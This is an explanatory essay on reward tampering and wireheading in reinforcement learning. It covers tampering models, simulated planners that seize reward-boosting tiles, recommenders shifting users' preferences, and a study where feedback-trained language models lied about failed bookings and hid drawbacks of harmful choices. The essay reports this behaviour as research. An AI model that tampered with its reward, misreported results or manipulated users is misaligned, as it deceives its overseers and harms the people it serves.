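# Agents that change their environment to raise their reward, and how this relates to wireheading

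## Rewards, environments and the origin of the term wireheading

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, with numerical rewards. The agent acts, receives a number, and over many attempts shifts toward the actions that bring higher numbers. Designers choose the reward so that earning it should mean doing some task, such as cleaning a room or winning a game. This can fail when the agent's actions can affect the system that produces the number, because altering a sensor or a score file may then earn more reward than doing the task. Writers on artificial intelligence often call such cases wireheading, a term they took from science fiction, which drew on experiments with rats in the 1950s.

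### The reinforcement-learning loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a chapter of the field's standard textbook, describes the usual formal model. At each time step t, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state S_t, and selects an action A_t. One step later it receives a reward R_{t+1}, always a single number, and enters a new state S_{t+1}. Everything outside the agent is the environment. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A problem with this structure is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

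One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states (battery high and battery low) and up to three actions (search, wait and recharge). The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it collects, and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

The agent's way of behaving is its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the total of the rewards still to come. Where the task breaks into separate attempts, such as plays of a game or runs through a maze, each attempt is an episode and the return can be a plain sum. A task without an end needs something else, since an endless sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting:

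G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present. A constant reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) after discounting, which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

The discount factor γ determines whether long preparations are worthwhile. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step, and five steps of unrewarded work would permanently raise this to 2 per step. At γ = 0.9, doing this work has a discounted value of about 11.8, compared with 10 for carrying on as before. At γ = 0.5, the values are 0.125 and 2. A far-sighted agent will therefore do unrewarded work that a short-sighted one skips, and this can include taking control of the source of its reward.

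The formalism rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which says that people can think of whatever they mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a received number, the reward. It is therefore important to choose the reward carefully. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program should earn reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for taking pieces, it might learn to take pieces and lose the game.

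### Where the reward comes from

In the textbook diagram, the reward is an arrow from a box marked "environment" to a box marked "agent". The diagram doesn't show what produces the reward. Sutton and Barto remark that natural and artificial learners presumably compute rewards inside their own bodies, but they still count the computation as external to the agent. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so even a robot's motors and sensors fall outside the agent. They argue that the reward computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily".

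The convention of treating the reward computation as part of the environment does not stop an agent from influencing it. An agent's actions affect its environment, so they may also affect the reward computation unless something physical prevents it, even if the agent cannot change that computation arbitrarily. A chess program has no such influence if its score is computed by code that no legal move can change. But a robot with arms may be able to interfere with a computer that scores it from the same building, so engineers have to ensure that the reward computation is beyond the robot's arbitrary control.

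In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe the parts of the system that produces an agent's reward, which they call the reward process. It typically contains a reward function, which is the rule or program that converts information about the world into a reward, and the sensors that supply the information. It may also contain a way for a user to correct the function, and it includes stored values and human judges where the designers rely on them. The reward process and the agent are both made of ordinary matter. Researchers call an agent embedded when it is part of the world it acts on, so that its actions can change its own parts and its reward process.

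An agent can tamper with its reward process only if it acts in the same environment in which that process runs. The clearest case is an agent that keeps learning while it works, and this is the only case Everitt and colleagues model. They expect many of their results to carry over to agents that learn from data gathered beforehand, but they leave the details to others.

When reward comes from a physical process that can go wrong, we need to distinguish observed reward from intended reward. The observed reward is the number the agent receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive if reward tracked what the designers want done. For example, a health insurer that wants customers to walk might give a discount for 10,000 steps a day, counted by a wristband. If a customer fastens the band to a dog's collar and gets the discount without walking, the observed reward is high but the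 intended reward is zero.

An agent's reward can differ from what its designers wanted even when no one has interfered with the measurement. The chess program that collects pieces and loses has left its reward process as the designers built it, but they chose to reward the wrong thing. Everitt and colleagues use the term reward tampering only for an agent's improper influence on the reward process itself.

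### From rat brains to software

The oldest experiments in this history were on animals. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. He and Peter Milner then tested the effect in a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal can press a lever, and published the result in December 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*.

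*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reviews the experiments that followed. In the basic experiment, a rat stepped on a pedal, which sent a shock of at most half a second to the tip of a wire in its brain. The pedal brought no other reward. With the current off, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and about five times an hour or less after that. The early presses happened because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box. With the current on and the wire in a rewarding spot, rats pressed 200 times an hour or more, and up to 7,000 times an hour at the best sites.

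Olds considered whether the pressing was only a compulsion brought on by a small box, but tests in a maze suggested it was not. On their first run of the day, before receiving any current, rats took over 100 seconds to reach the pedal on day one and 12 seconds on day four, so they had learned where the stimulation was and went there. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the stimulation, and endured far more pain than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal. Olds concluded that the current probably excites cells that normally respond to food and sex, which would mean that it produced the effect of a meal without any food.

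In Olds's data, how much a rat pressed the pedal depended on where its electrode ended. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then started again at the same rate. A rat with an electrode farther forward, in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times a day when it had the pedal all day, which looks like ordinary satiation. Later writers have simplified these results, including Everitt and colleagues, who repeat the common version in which the rats forgot to eat and sleep.

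The human evidence is mixed too. *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, a text by the physiologist José Delgado reposted on HedWeb, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a small stimulator for seventeen weeks. He could choose among several points in his brain, and a counter logged his choices. He most often stimulated a point in the septal region. This made him feel good, as if an orgasm were building, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy. A single patient proves little, but his experience was different from the helpless bliss depicted in fiction.

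Larry Niven's fiction mattered most. The magazine *Galaxy* published his novella "The Organleggers" in January 1969, and it later appeared as "Death by Ecstasy". According to the plot summary in SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), a detective in 2123 finds an old friend dead in an armchair, grinning. The man starved over several weeks while a device in his skull, a "droud", stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain. Niven calls such a person a current addict.

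Popular accounts usually credit the same novella with the word "wirehead", perhaps wrongly. In the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who had browsed through the story reported finding "current addiction" but not "wirehead", which did appear in Niven's "The Defenseless Dead", first published in 1973. Another participant remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959), but gave no passage. This evidence is thin, and an earlier use could easily turn up. Niven's use of the idea can safely be dated to 1969, but 1973 is a better guess for the word.

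By the mid-2010s, AI researchers were using the term in technical writing. Everitt and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom (2014) and Roman Yampolskiy (2015) for using it to describe agents that tamper with the program that computes their reward, or with that program's output. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treated wireheading as one case of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the literal terms of its objective in an easy way that defeats the purpose. How broadly the term should apply is still disputed. The original experiments bear on this dispute because the rats only stepped on a pedal, an object in their environment, and never touched their own wiring. Experimenters had put the electrode in place.

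### A cleaning robot and its diagram

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their paper with a fictional office-cleaning robot. They noted that if the robot earns reward for an office free of messes, it might switch off its own vision so that it finds none. In a simpler version of this example, the robot stands in a room with ten pieces of dirt and can remove one piece per step. After every step, a camera on the robot takes a picture of the whole floor. A program on a computer elsewhere in the building counts the pieces of dirt in the picture and sends the robot a reward of 10 minus the count. An episode lasts ten steps.

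The intended reward is 10 minus the number of pieces in the room. The observed reward matches it at every step as long as the picture shows the floor correctly. In that case, a robot that cleans steadily receives 1, then 2, and so on up to 10, for a return of 55 without discounting, or about 30.3 at γ = 0.9. If the picture showed a bare floor from the first step while all ten pieces lay where they were, the undiscounted observed return would be 100, almost twice the return from steady cleaning, and the intended return would be 0.

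A causal influence diagram shows where such a gap can arise. It is a graph of decisions, events and rewards, with arrows marking what can influence what. Everitt and colleagues draw decisions as squares, the quantities the agent maximises as diamonds, and everything else as circles. The diagram below covers one step of the robot's work and uses square, angled and round brackets for those shapes.

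```
(old image) ...> [action] ---> (dirt) -----> (new image) ---> <reward>
                     |                            ^              ^
                     +-------> (camera) ----------+              |


(reward program)
```

A solid arrow stands for causal influence. The action can change the dirt and the camera, for instance where the camera points. The dirt and the camera together determine the new image, and the reward program turns that image into the observed reward. The dotted arrow into the action is an information link, which shows what information the robot has when it chooses. The diagram leaves out the intended reward, which depends only on the dirt, because the robot never receives it.

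The graph's purpose is to identify instrumental goals, the things an agent can bring about as a means to reward. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must raise the observed reward. Changing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows in the graph from a decision to a reward. The dirt lies on such a path, as the designers hoped, and so does the camera.

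The robot's action does not affect the reward program, since no arrow runs from the action to the program. This assumes that the building keeps the robot from accessing the computer, and a network connection could make that assumption false.

A further rule covers anything that affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, as the old image does in the diagram. An earlier decision could gain from changing that image only by making it more informative, for example by turning on a light so that the robot can see where the dirt is. Over several steps, however, each image also feeds into the reward for its own step, so changing the image can raise the reward directly.

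The graph rules out an instrumental goal where no path exists, but a path shows only that influence is possible. The actual probabilities may still make that influence worthless. For example, if the designers have sealed the camera in a housing that the robot cannot move or cover, the robot's action has no effect on the camera, even though the graph has an arrow from one to the other. The graph also doesn't show whether a given robot is capable enough to find the path through the camera and use it.

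The robot's situation raises three questions. In what ways can an agent raise its observed reward by changing its environment without doing the intended task? Is this wireheading, or does that word mean something narrower? What should designers of rewards and environments do about it?

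## How an agent can alter the measurement of its reward

The cleaning robot's camera records the dirt on a floor, and a program uses the camera's images to compute a reward, which is stored as a number in a computer's memory. If the robot's actions can affect the camera, the program or the memory, it may be able to raise its observed reward without removing any dirt.

### From the floor to the stored number

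A robot without access to any computer can still change a sensor's surroundings. It could hang a cloth over a camera or, in an example from Everitt and colleagues, put a picture in front of it. The camera and the program would still work as their makers intended. Tomato Watering, a small test environment, is similar. An agent on a grid is supposed to water tomatoes, which dry out at random, but the grid also contains a bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained an agent in this environment with a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action with a neural network. The agent learned to exploit the bucket.

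Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of the same grid to language models without training them on it. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in observed reward but 3.41 on a hidden measure of how well it did the task. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both measures. They call GPT-5-mini's gap consistent with exploiting the observation channel, but their prompts left out the goal and the reward structure, so the model may have ended up at the bucket without pursuing reward.

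A fault in the sensor itself can also raise the agent's reward. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. An agent may not have to touch the sensor. Opryshko and colleagues changed a simulated legged robot so that heavy footfalls at high speed corrupt a motion sensor and add ten times the contact force to the reward. A standard learner trained with this bonus did worse than one trained on the true reward. The researchers suspect this is because chasing high contact forces does not produce a stable gait.

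An agent may also be able to alter the reward program, the next step after the sensor. A bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. So an agent may be able to change a program even when it can only make legal moves in a game. They also describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update to replace the reward function with one that always returns the maximum.

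The last thing an agent can alter is the reward number itself. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes a hypothetical cleaning agent that finds the memory address of its reward and writes the highest value there. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar setup in a simulated world, where physical registers held the agent's feedback. One agent, which learned from approval of its actions, mostly gathered apples as intended, but when its usual route brought it close to a register, it corrupted the feedback, for example by spinning the register or carrying it around.

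Everitt and colleagues sort these ways of altering the measurement into two kinds. Reward-function tampering changes the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its output, including the stored number. Input tampering changes the information that reaches the reward function, so it includes altering the sensor or its surroundings. When a person supplies the reward, an agent can also alter the measurement by influencing that person, although this takes different methods.

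### When the agent can change the reward function

The first formal model of Everitt and colleagues is a Markov decision process with a changeable parameter, Θ^R_t, which determines what the reward function rewards at time t. The observed reward is

R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t)

A second parameter, Θ^R_*, represents what the designers want and never changes, so the intended reward is R(S_t; Θ^R_*). Both formulas use the same state, so the two rewards can differ only if the parameters differ. At each step, the next value Θ^R_{t+1} depends on the current value, the state, Θ^R_* (because the user may correct the parameter) and the agent's action (because the agent may interfere with it).

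An action can affect the next reward along two paths. The path A_1 → S_2 → R_2 runs through the state of the world, and the designers hope the agent will use this one. The path A_1 → Θ^R_2 → R_2 runs through the reward function. A standard agent maximises the sum of its observed rewards regardless of the path, so changing the reward function may be an instrumental goal for it. The agent would gain nothing from this if the function already gave every state the maximum reward.

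Everitt and colleagues illustrate the model with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. The designers want diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area. The observed reward at each step is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each Θ is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the grid. When the agent steps on that tile, the sign flips. Another tile represents the user, who sets Θ_diamond and Θ_rock to their intended values of +1 and −1 whenever the agent passes. At the start the values are reversed, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

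An agent that passes the user and then pushes a diamond into the goal area observes a reward of 1 per step, which is also the intended reward. If it walks around the user and pushes in a rock, it still observes 1 per step, but the intended reward is −1. An optimal reward maximiser can observe more reward than in either case. It makes the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds both +1, for example by avoiding the user and stepping once on the diamond tile, and then collects both. One of each in the goal area gives an observed reward of 2 per step and an intended reward of 0.

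This prediction assumes an agent that already plans perfectly. Opryshko and colleagues tested a learner in a variant of the grid, where a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10 per step while a diamond stays at +1. They trained a DDQN agent on a version without the switch and then moved it to the full version, where it learned to exploit the switch. With the switch on, a rock gave ten times as much observed reward as a diamond, so the result is good evidence that a trial-and-error learner can find such a switch when the gain is large, but weaker evidence that it can when the gain is small.

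Not every change an agent makes to its reward function is tampering. For example, designers want the agent to change the function by going to the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering in terms of the designers' assumptions. Designers assume, explicitly or implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, and expect that if they do, the reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. The model represents these conditions as a set of state-action pairs. The agent tampers with the reward function when it influences the function by making one of the conditions fail.

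On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the designers assume that the agent will neither avoid the user nor visit the parameter tiles. Avoiding the user therefore counts as tampering, even though it does not change the agent's reward function.

An ordinary Markov decision process does not include such conditions. This grid could be written as one by making the two parameters part of the state. The reward would then be a fixed function of the enlarged state, and stepping on the diamond tile would be just another move that leads to higher rewards. In a board game with the same positions, moves and rewards, where a special square makes diamonds valuable, using that square would be good play. The grid and the game differ in which part of the world the designers regard as the reward function and in what they assumed about the agent's behaviour toward it. The transition probabilities and rewards contain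 neither fact, so the model must include them separately.

The definition is only as exact as the designers' assumptions. If the designers never wrote these down, people can later disagree about whether an agent tampered, even if they have a complete record of its actions.

### When the agent can change the inputs

In the second model the reward function can stay as it is, but it no longer receives the true state. It receives an observation,

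O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

and the reward depends on this observation, or more generally on the whole history of observations and actions. S_t describes the features that matter for the task, such as where the dirt lies. Θ^O_t describes how those features turn into an observation, including whether anything covers the lens. The path that invites tampering is A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2.

Some variation in Θ^O is normal. When a robot turns its head, its camera shows a different part of the room, as the designers expected. Input tampering begins when the agent changes the relationship between the task's features and the observation beyond the range the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues defined input tampering by the features that matter for the task because of cases like the picture in front of the camera. The camera's relationship to the whole world is unchanged, since it still shows whatever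 is in front of it, but its images no longer depend on the dirt.

In the second rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent and the reward function share a view of only four tiles, above and to the right of the agent. The reward is the number of diamonds in the most recent observation of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. To get the most observed reward, the agent visits the fake-diamond tile repeatedly until fake diamonds fill its view, and then goes to the goal area. Every goal tile in view then appears to hold a diamond, even though the agent has not moved the real one.

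Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function takes a string of bits as its input, so engineers can test it on any string they like. The process that produces the observation takes a situation in the world as its input, and nobody can set up every situation a robot might create. Input tampering should therefore be harder to find by testing in advance.

An agent that shares its observations with its reward function loses information when it replaces them with fake ones, and it may need that information to earn later rewards. This weakens the incentive to tamper. The agent avoids this loss if it and the reward function have separate sensors, for example if the reward depends on a ceiling camera that the robot does not use to navigate. In the most extreme hypothetical case, the agent builds a "delusion box" around itself and its reward function and controls everything that reaches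 them.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) models the choice between tampering and honest work. In its model, a task action affects the next observation only through the state it leads to, while a wireheading action changes the observation directly. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, one wireheading action always gives an expected observed reward of 1, and no task action gives more than r_task, which is below 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that repeats the wireheading action gets a return of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. One task action followed by the best possible behaviour is worth at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r_task. The agent therefore prefers the wireheading action in every state.

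This proof depends on the strong assumptions that the wireheading action is available everywhere and takes effect immediately, and that honest work always earns less than the maximum reward.

### Covering the robot's camera

The cleaning robot is a case where honest work can reach the maximum. Let the program now send minus the number of pieces of dirt in the picture. This is 10 less than before at every step, so it ranks the robot's options over ten steps in the same way. With ten pieces on the floor at the start, steady cleaning gives −9, then −8, and so on until the room is clean:

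−9 − 8 − 7 − 6 − 5 − 4 − 3 − 2 − 1 − 0 = −45

If the robot covers the camera with a cloth at the first step, the program finds no dirt in any of the ten dark pictures, and the observed return is 0. The intended return is −100, because all ten pieces stay on the floor for all ten steps.

The cloth raises the robot's total reward by 45, whether over ten steps or a thousand, because an honest robot also gets 0 at every step once it has finished cleaning. No picture can give more than 0 per step. The advantage would keep growing if people kept bringing in dirt, since the honest robot would keep losing reward.

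The cloth may also take time to fetch. If the robot needs four steps to get it while the camera still shows ten pieces, it loses 40, then covers the camera at the fifth step and gets 0 from there on. Its total of −40 is slightly better than the −45 it would get by cleaning. If fetching took five steps, the robot would lose 50, and cleaning would be better.

Even with the cloth four steps away, the robot has to plan far enough ahead to see the benefit of fetching it. Over the next six steps, the total penalty is 39 for cleaning and 40 for fetching the cloth, so a robot that plans only six steps ahead will clean. Over seven steps, the penalty for cleaning rises to 42 while the penalty for fetching stays at 40, so a robot that plans seven steps ahead will fetch the cloth.

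A cloth can only change the program's input, so it can't raise the reward above the highest value the program gives to any picture, which is 0 here. Changes to later links in the chain don't have this limit. A robot that could rewrite the program might make it return 1,000 for every picture, and one that could write to the right memory address might store the largest number that fits there.

### Six points of intervention

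Majha and colleagues divide the chain more finely than Everitt and colleagues do. They separate each signal from the function that produces it and add the agent's beliefs about the world. This gives six things an agent might change, and they count changing any of them as wireheading. The table applies these six to a cleaning robot.

| What the agent changes | What a cleaning robot might do | Where it offers a gain |
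|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Write the maximum into the memory address that holds its reward | Wherever the agent can reach the signal |
| Reward function | Make the program return the maximum in every case | Wherever the agent can reach the function |
| Observation signal | Replace each incoming picture with one of a clean floor | Where reward depends on observations |
| Observation function | Alter the camera so that any floor looks clean | Where reward depends on observations |
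| Belief | Edit its memory to hold the belief that the room is clean | Where reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update | Replace the updating program with one that always concludes that the room is clean | Where reward depends on beliefs |

The last column follows from the arrows in their causal diagrams. If the environment computed reward directly from the true state, no arrow would run from observations to reward, so the agent would gain nothing from false observations. Majha and colleagues argue that real rewards always depend on some observation of the state, and this opens the third and fourth points to manipulation.

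In 2012, Bill Hibbard suggested that designers base reward on the agent's model of the world, a remedy that Everitt and colleagues later developed. A robot with such a reward gains nothing by closing its eyes as long as it updates its beliefs sensibly, since not seeing the dirt gives it no reason to believe that the dirt has gone. But the robot must store its beliefs somewhere too, and if it can inspect and edit its own memory, it might write in the belief that earns the most reward. Majha and colleagues consider whether this could still happen under perfect Bayesian updating, in which evidence alone determines each new belief, and say the answer is unclear.

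They also acknowledge that some changes at these six points may be welcome. An agent might improve the data it collects by altering its observation function, as when a robot wipes a dirty lens.

### What simulated planners did

Majha and colleagues tested part of this scheme with approximations of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its experiences, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, had written simplified versions that run in a web browser and included a demonstration of wireheading. In the demonstration, an agent searches a maze for a dispenser that gives rewards. If the agent visits a blue tile in the maze, every later reward is about 10^16, roughly the largest whole number that JavaScript can handle safely.

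In his demonstration, the agent could plan six steps ahead. It searched for the dispenser normally until the blue tile came within six steps, then went straight to the tile. After that, every action brought the maximum reward, and the agent did nothing useful.

Majha and colleagues used this simulation and added three variants, on grids from 7 × 7 to 20 × 20. The agents paid a small penalty for moving and a larger one for hitting a wall. They knew the position of every tile from the start, except the dispenser. The blue tile offered a different change in each simulation:

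- In the original version, it replaced the reward signal with the largest feasible number.
- In the second, it changed the reward function so that every state gave the maximum.
- In the third, it replaced all later observations with a view in which gold, the most rewarding thing to observe, surrounded the agent.
- In the fourth, it changed the observation function so that every tile appeared to contain gold.

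The agents took all four. Majha and colleagues did not simulate the two changes to beliefs, so that part of their scheme remains theoretical.

The agents sometimes missed the opportunity because they had too little computing power to find it. Majha and colleagues report that agents with a long enough planning horizon took it consistently, but they don't give the horizons or the success rates. Aslanides's own tests suggest that agents with a long horizon also need enough computing power to examine the futures within it. His agents judge plans by sampling possible futures, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon. In an ordinary maze, a longer horizon alone changed performance little, and an agent with very few samples never found the dispenser.

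The agent in the original demonstration headed for the blue tile without ever having stood on it, so its model must already have predicted what the tile would do. These simulations are therefore evidence about what a planner does once it can foresee the benefit of tampering, but not about how an agent would discover an unknown flaw in its reward process.

An agent can discover this by accident. Opryshko and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm the task of reaching a target that moved to a random place in each episode. They also added a hidden button, which gave a one-time reward bonus of 50 if the tip of the arm stayed in a small fixed region for 15 steps in a row. Random movements almost never triggered it. But when a target was inside that region, doing the intended task kept the arm there. After such an episode, TD3, a standard learning algorithm for continuous movements, consistently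 discovered the button.

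## How an agent can make the task or its judges easier to satisfy

Even if designers seal a robot's camera, check its reward program and protect its memory, the robot may still be able to change what the camera records, for example by putting dirt on the floor. A system whose reward depends on people's reactions can change those people or which people it deals with.

### Creating work

Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes may make messes to clean up. Suppose the cleaning robot now gets a reward of 1 for each piece of dirt it removes, and an episode lasts 20 steps and starts with ten pieces on the floor. A robot that only cleans earns 10 in the first ten steps and nothing after that. A robot that spends the last ten steps alternately dropping a piece and picking it up earns 5 more, for a total of 15. If it can empty its whole bin onto the floor at step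 11, it can clean for the remaining nine steps and earn a total of 19.

Dropping pieces in order to clean them up is reward gaming, because the program still counts every removal correctly and the reward process is unchanged. It takes less foresight than fetching a cloth to cover the camera. The robot drops a piece in one step and gets the reward for removing it in the next, so a robot with a clean floor will do this if it plans just two steps ahead. The gain also keeps growing, unlike the gain from covering the camera. Over a thousand steps, spilling and cleaning one piece at a time earns a reward of 505, compared with 10 for cleaning without spilling. Rewarding net change, so that each dropped piece subtracts 1, would remove the gain.

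A system can also change what it measures without planning to. Amodei and colleagues describe an algorithm that places advertisements and shows the popular ones in larger type. The larger type attracts more clicks, which lead to even larger type, so an advertisement that was briefly popular can become permanently dominant. The designers wanted clicks to show which advertisements were most useful. The click counts are still accurate, but they now partly reflect the size of the type.

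### Changing who uses the system

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It might change which people use it, as when inflammatory articles drive away moderate readers and attract people with extreme views, or it might change what the same people click on. If a program trained to predict road crashes from summer data is then used on snowy roads, its inputs have also shifted, but the shift is not auto-induced because the program did not cause it.

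Whether a system exploits such a shift depends partly on its training method. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent. For instance, a recommender that learns only from the click immediately after each recommendation isn't rewarded for making its future users more predictable.

They tested how reliably this works with a small game based on the prisoner's dilemma. At each step an agent cooperates (C_t = 1) or defects (C_t = 0), and receives

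R_t = C_{t−1} − ½C_t − ½

Constant cooperation earns 0 per step and constant defection earns −½, but cooperating always earns ½ less than defecting on the current step. The agents had a discount factor of γ = 0, so the designers expected them to defect. Cooperating here stands for giving up reward now to improve one's own future environment.

Agents with an ordinary learning algorithm defected almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to their settings. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but population-based training copied the agents that were doing well, and an agent could be doing well because it had cooperated earlier.

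Another standard algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, with the discount factor γ set to 0 and no population. When an agent that seldom changes its policy cooperates, it has usually cooperated at the previous step too, so cooperation and higher rewards occur together in its data. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

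A second test used prediction instead of rewards. Learners had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was 0. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number was a mistake, but it removed all the randomness from the first number at the next step. Ordinary learners avoided the mistake, while large populations often learned to make it.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Each time it showed a type of user a topic at the top of the page, users of that type became more interested in the topic. Users also became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the audience change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user.

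The rules of the simulation guaranteed that recommendations would change users, so the experiment is not evidence that real readers change this much. It does show that a different training method can increase the change even when the measure of success stays the same. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and caused less change below that level.

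The researchers also tried rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that any later benefit from one learner's actions went to the next learner. This largely removed the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests but did not work well for the recommender.

### When the judge's preferences can change

A recommender's users are also its judges, since their clicks are its reward. Changing them can therefore change the reward process itself. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds a parameter θ_t to the ordinary state s_t. This parameter stands for everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change both:

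T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. θ is mathematically similar to the changeable reward parameter in Everitt and colleagues' model, but this model lacks their additional fixed parameter for what the designers want. A person may approve of an event under today's values and object to it under next year's, and the model does not specify which evaluation should count.

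In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want the system to show them to him, even if he later comes to believe them. If it shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and always wants to see more. No policy is best by both his original values and his new ones.

Designers might decide to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do roughly this when they count clicks. The system then maximises

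Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The system receives a reward of −100 for showing Bob the first conspiracy theory and 100 for each later one. A system that plans one or two steps ahead gains nothing by converting him, but one that plans three or more steps ahead will do so. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases in which nothing is random and preferences can change only once. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, every optimal policy will cause the change, provided the horizon is long enough.

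Short horizons also cause problems, because some kinds of influence raise reward immediately. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now but damages trust later, so a system has a reason to avoid it only if its horizon is long enough to include that damage. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Designers could instead score everything by the person's initial preferences. But if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when they record his preferences, the system will keep him believing in them. Such a system can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. To serve this ambition, an assistant encourages him until he becomes a poet, but he then dislikes the life.

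Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives of this sort. Each either rewards some undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often allows only inaction. One requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person could come to have, and in Bob's case only doing nothing meets this requirement. These are toy examples with numbers chosen to make the point, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

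### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training can produce manipulation in practice. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

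- Some users described a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and approved when the model supported it. The model learned to encourage them.
- Others asked political questions and approved of agreement. The model came to agree with even the most extreme views.
- Others wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
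- Others were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. If they did it, they had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users chose the harmful action much more often.

Only some of these cases involve changing the judge. The users who approved of encouragement or agreement already wanted what the model gave them. The lie about the booking misinformed users without changing what they wanted, much like putting a cloth over a camera. The clearest case of changing the judge is the advice about smoking, where the model changed what users did and therefore how they later rated it, but Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

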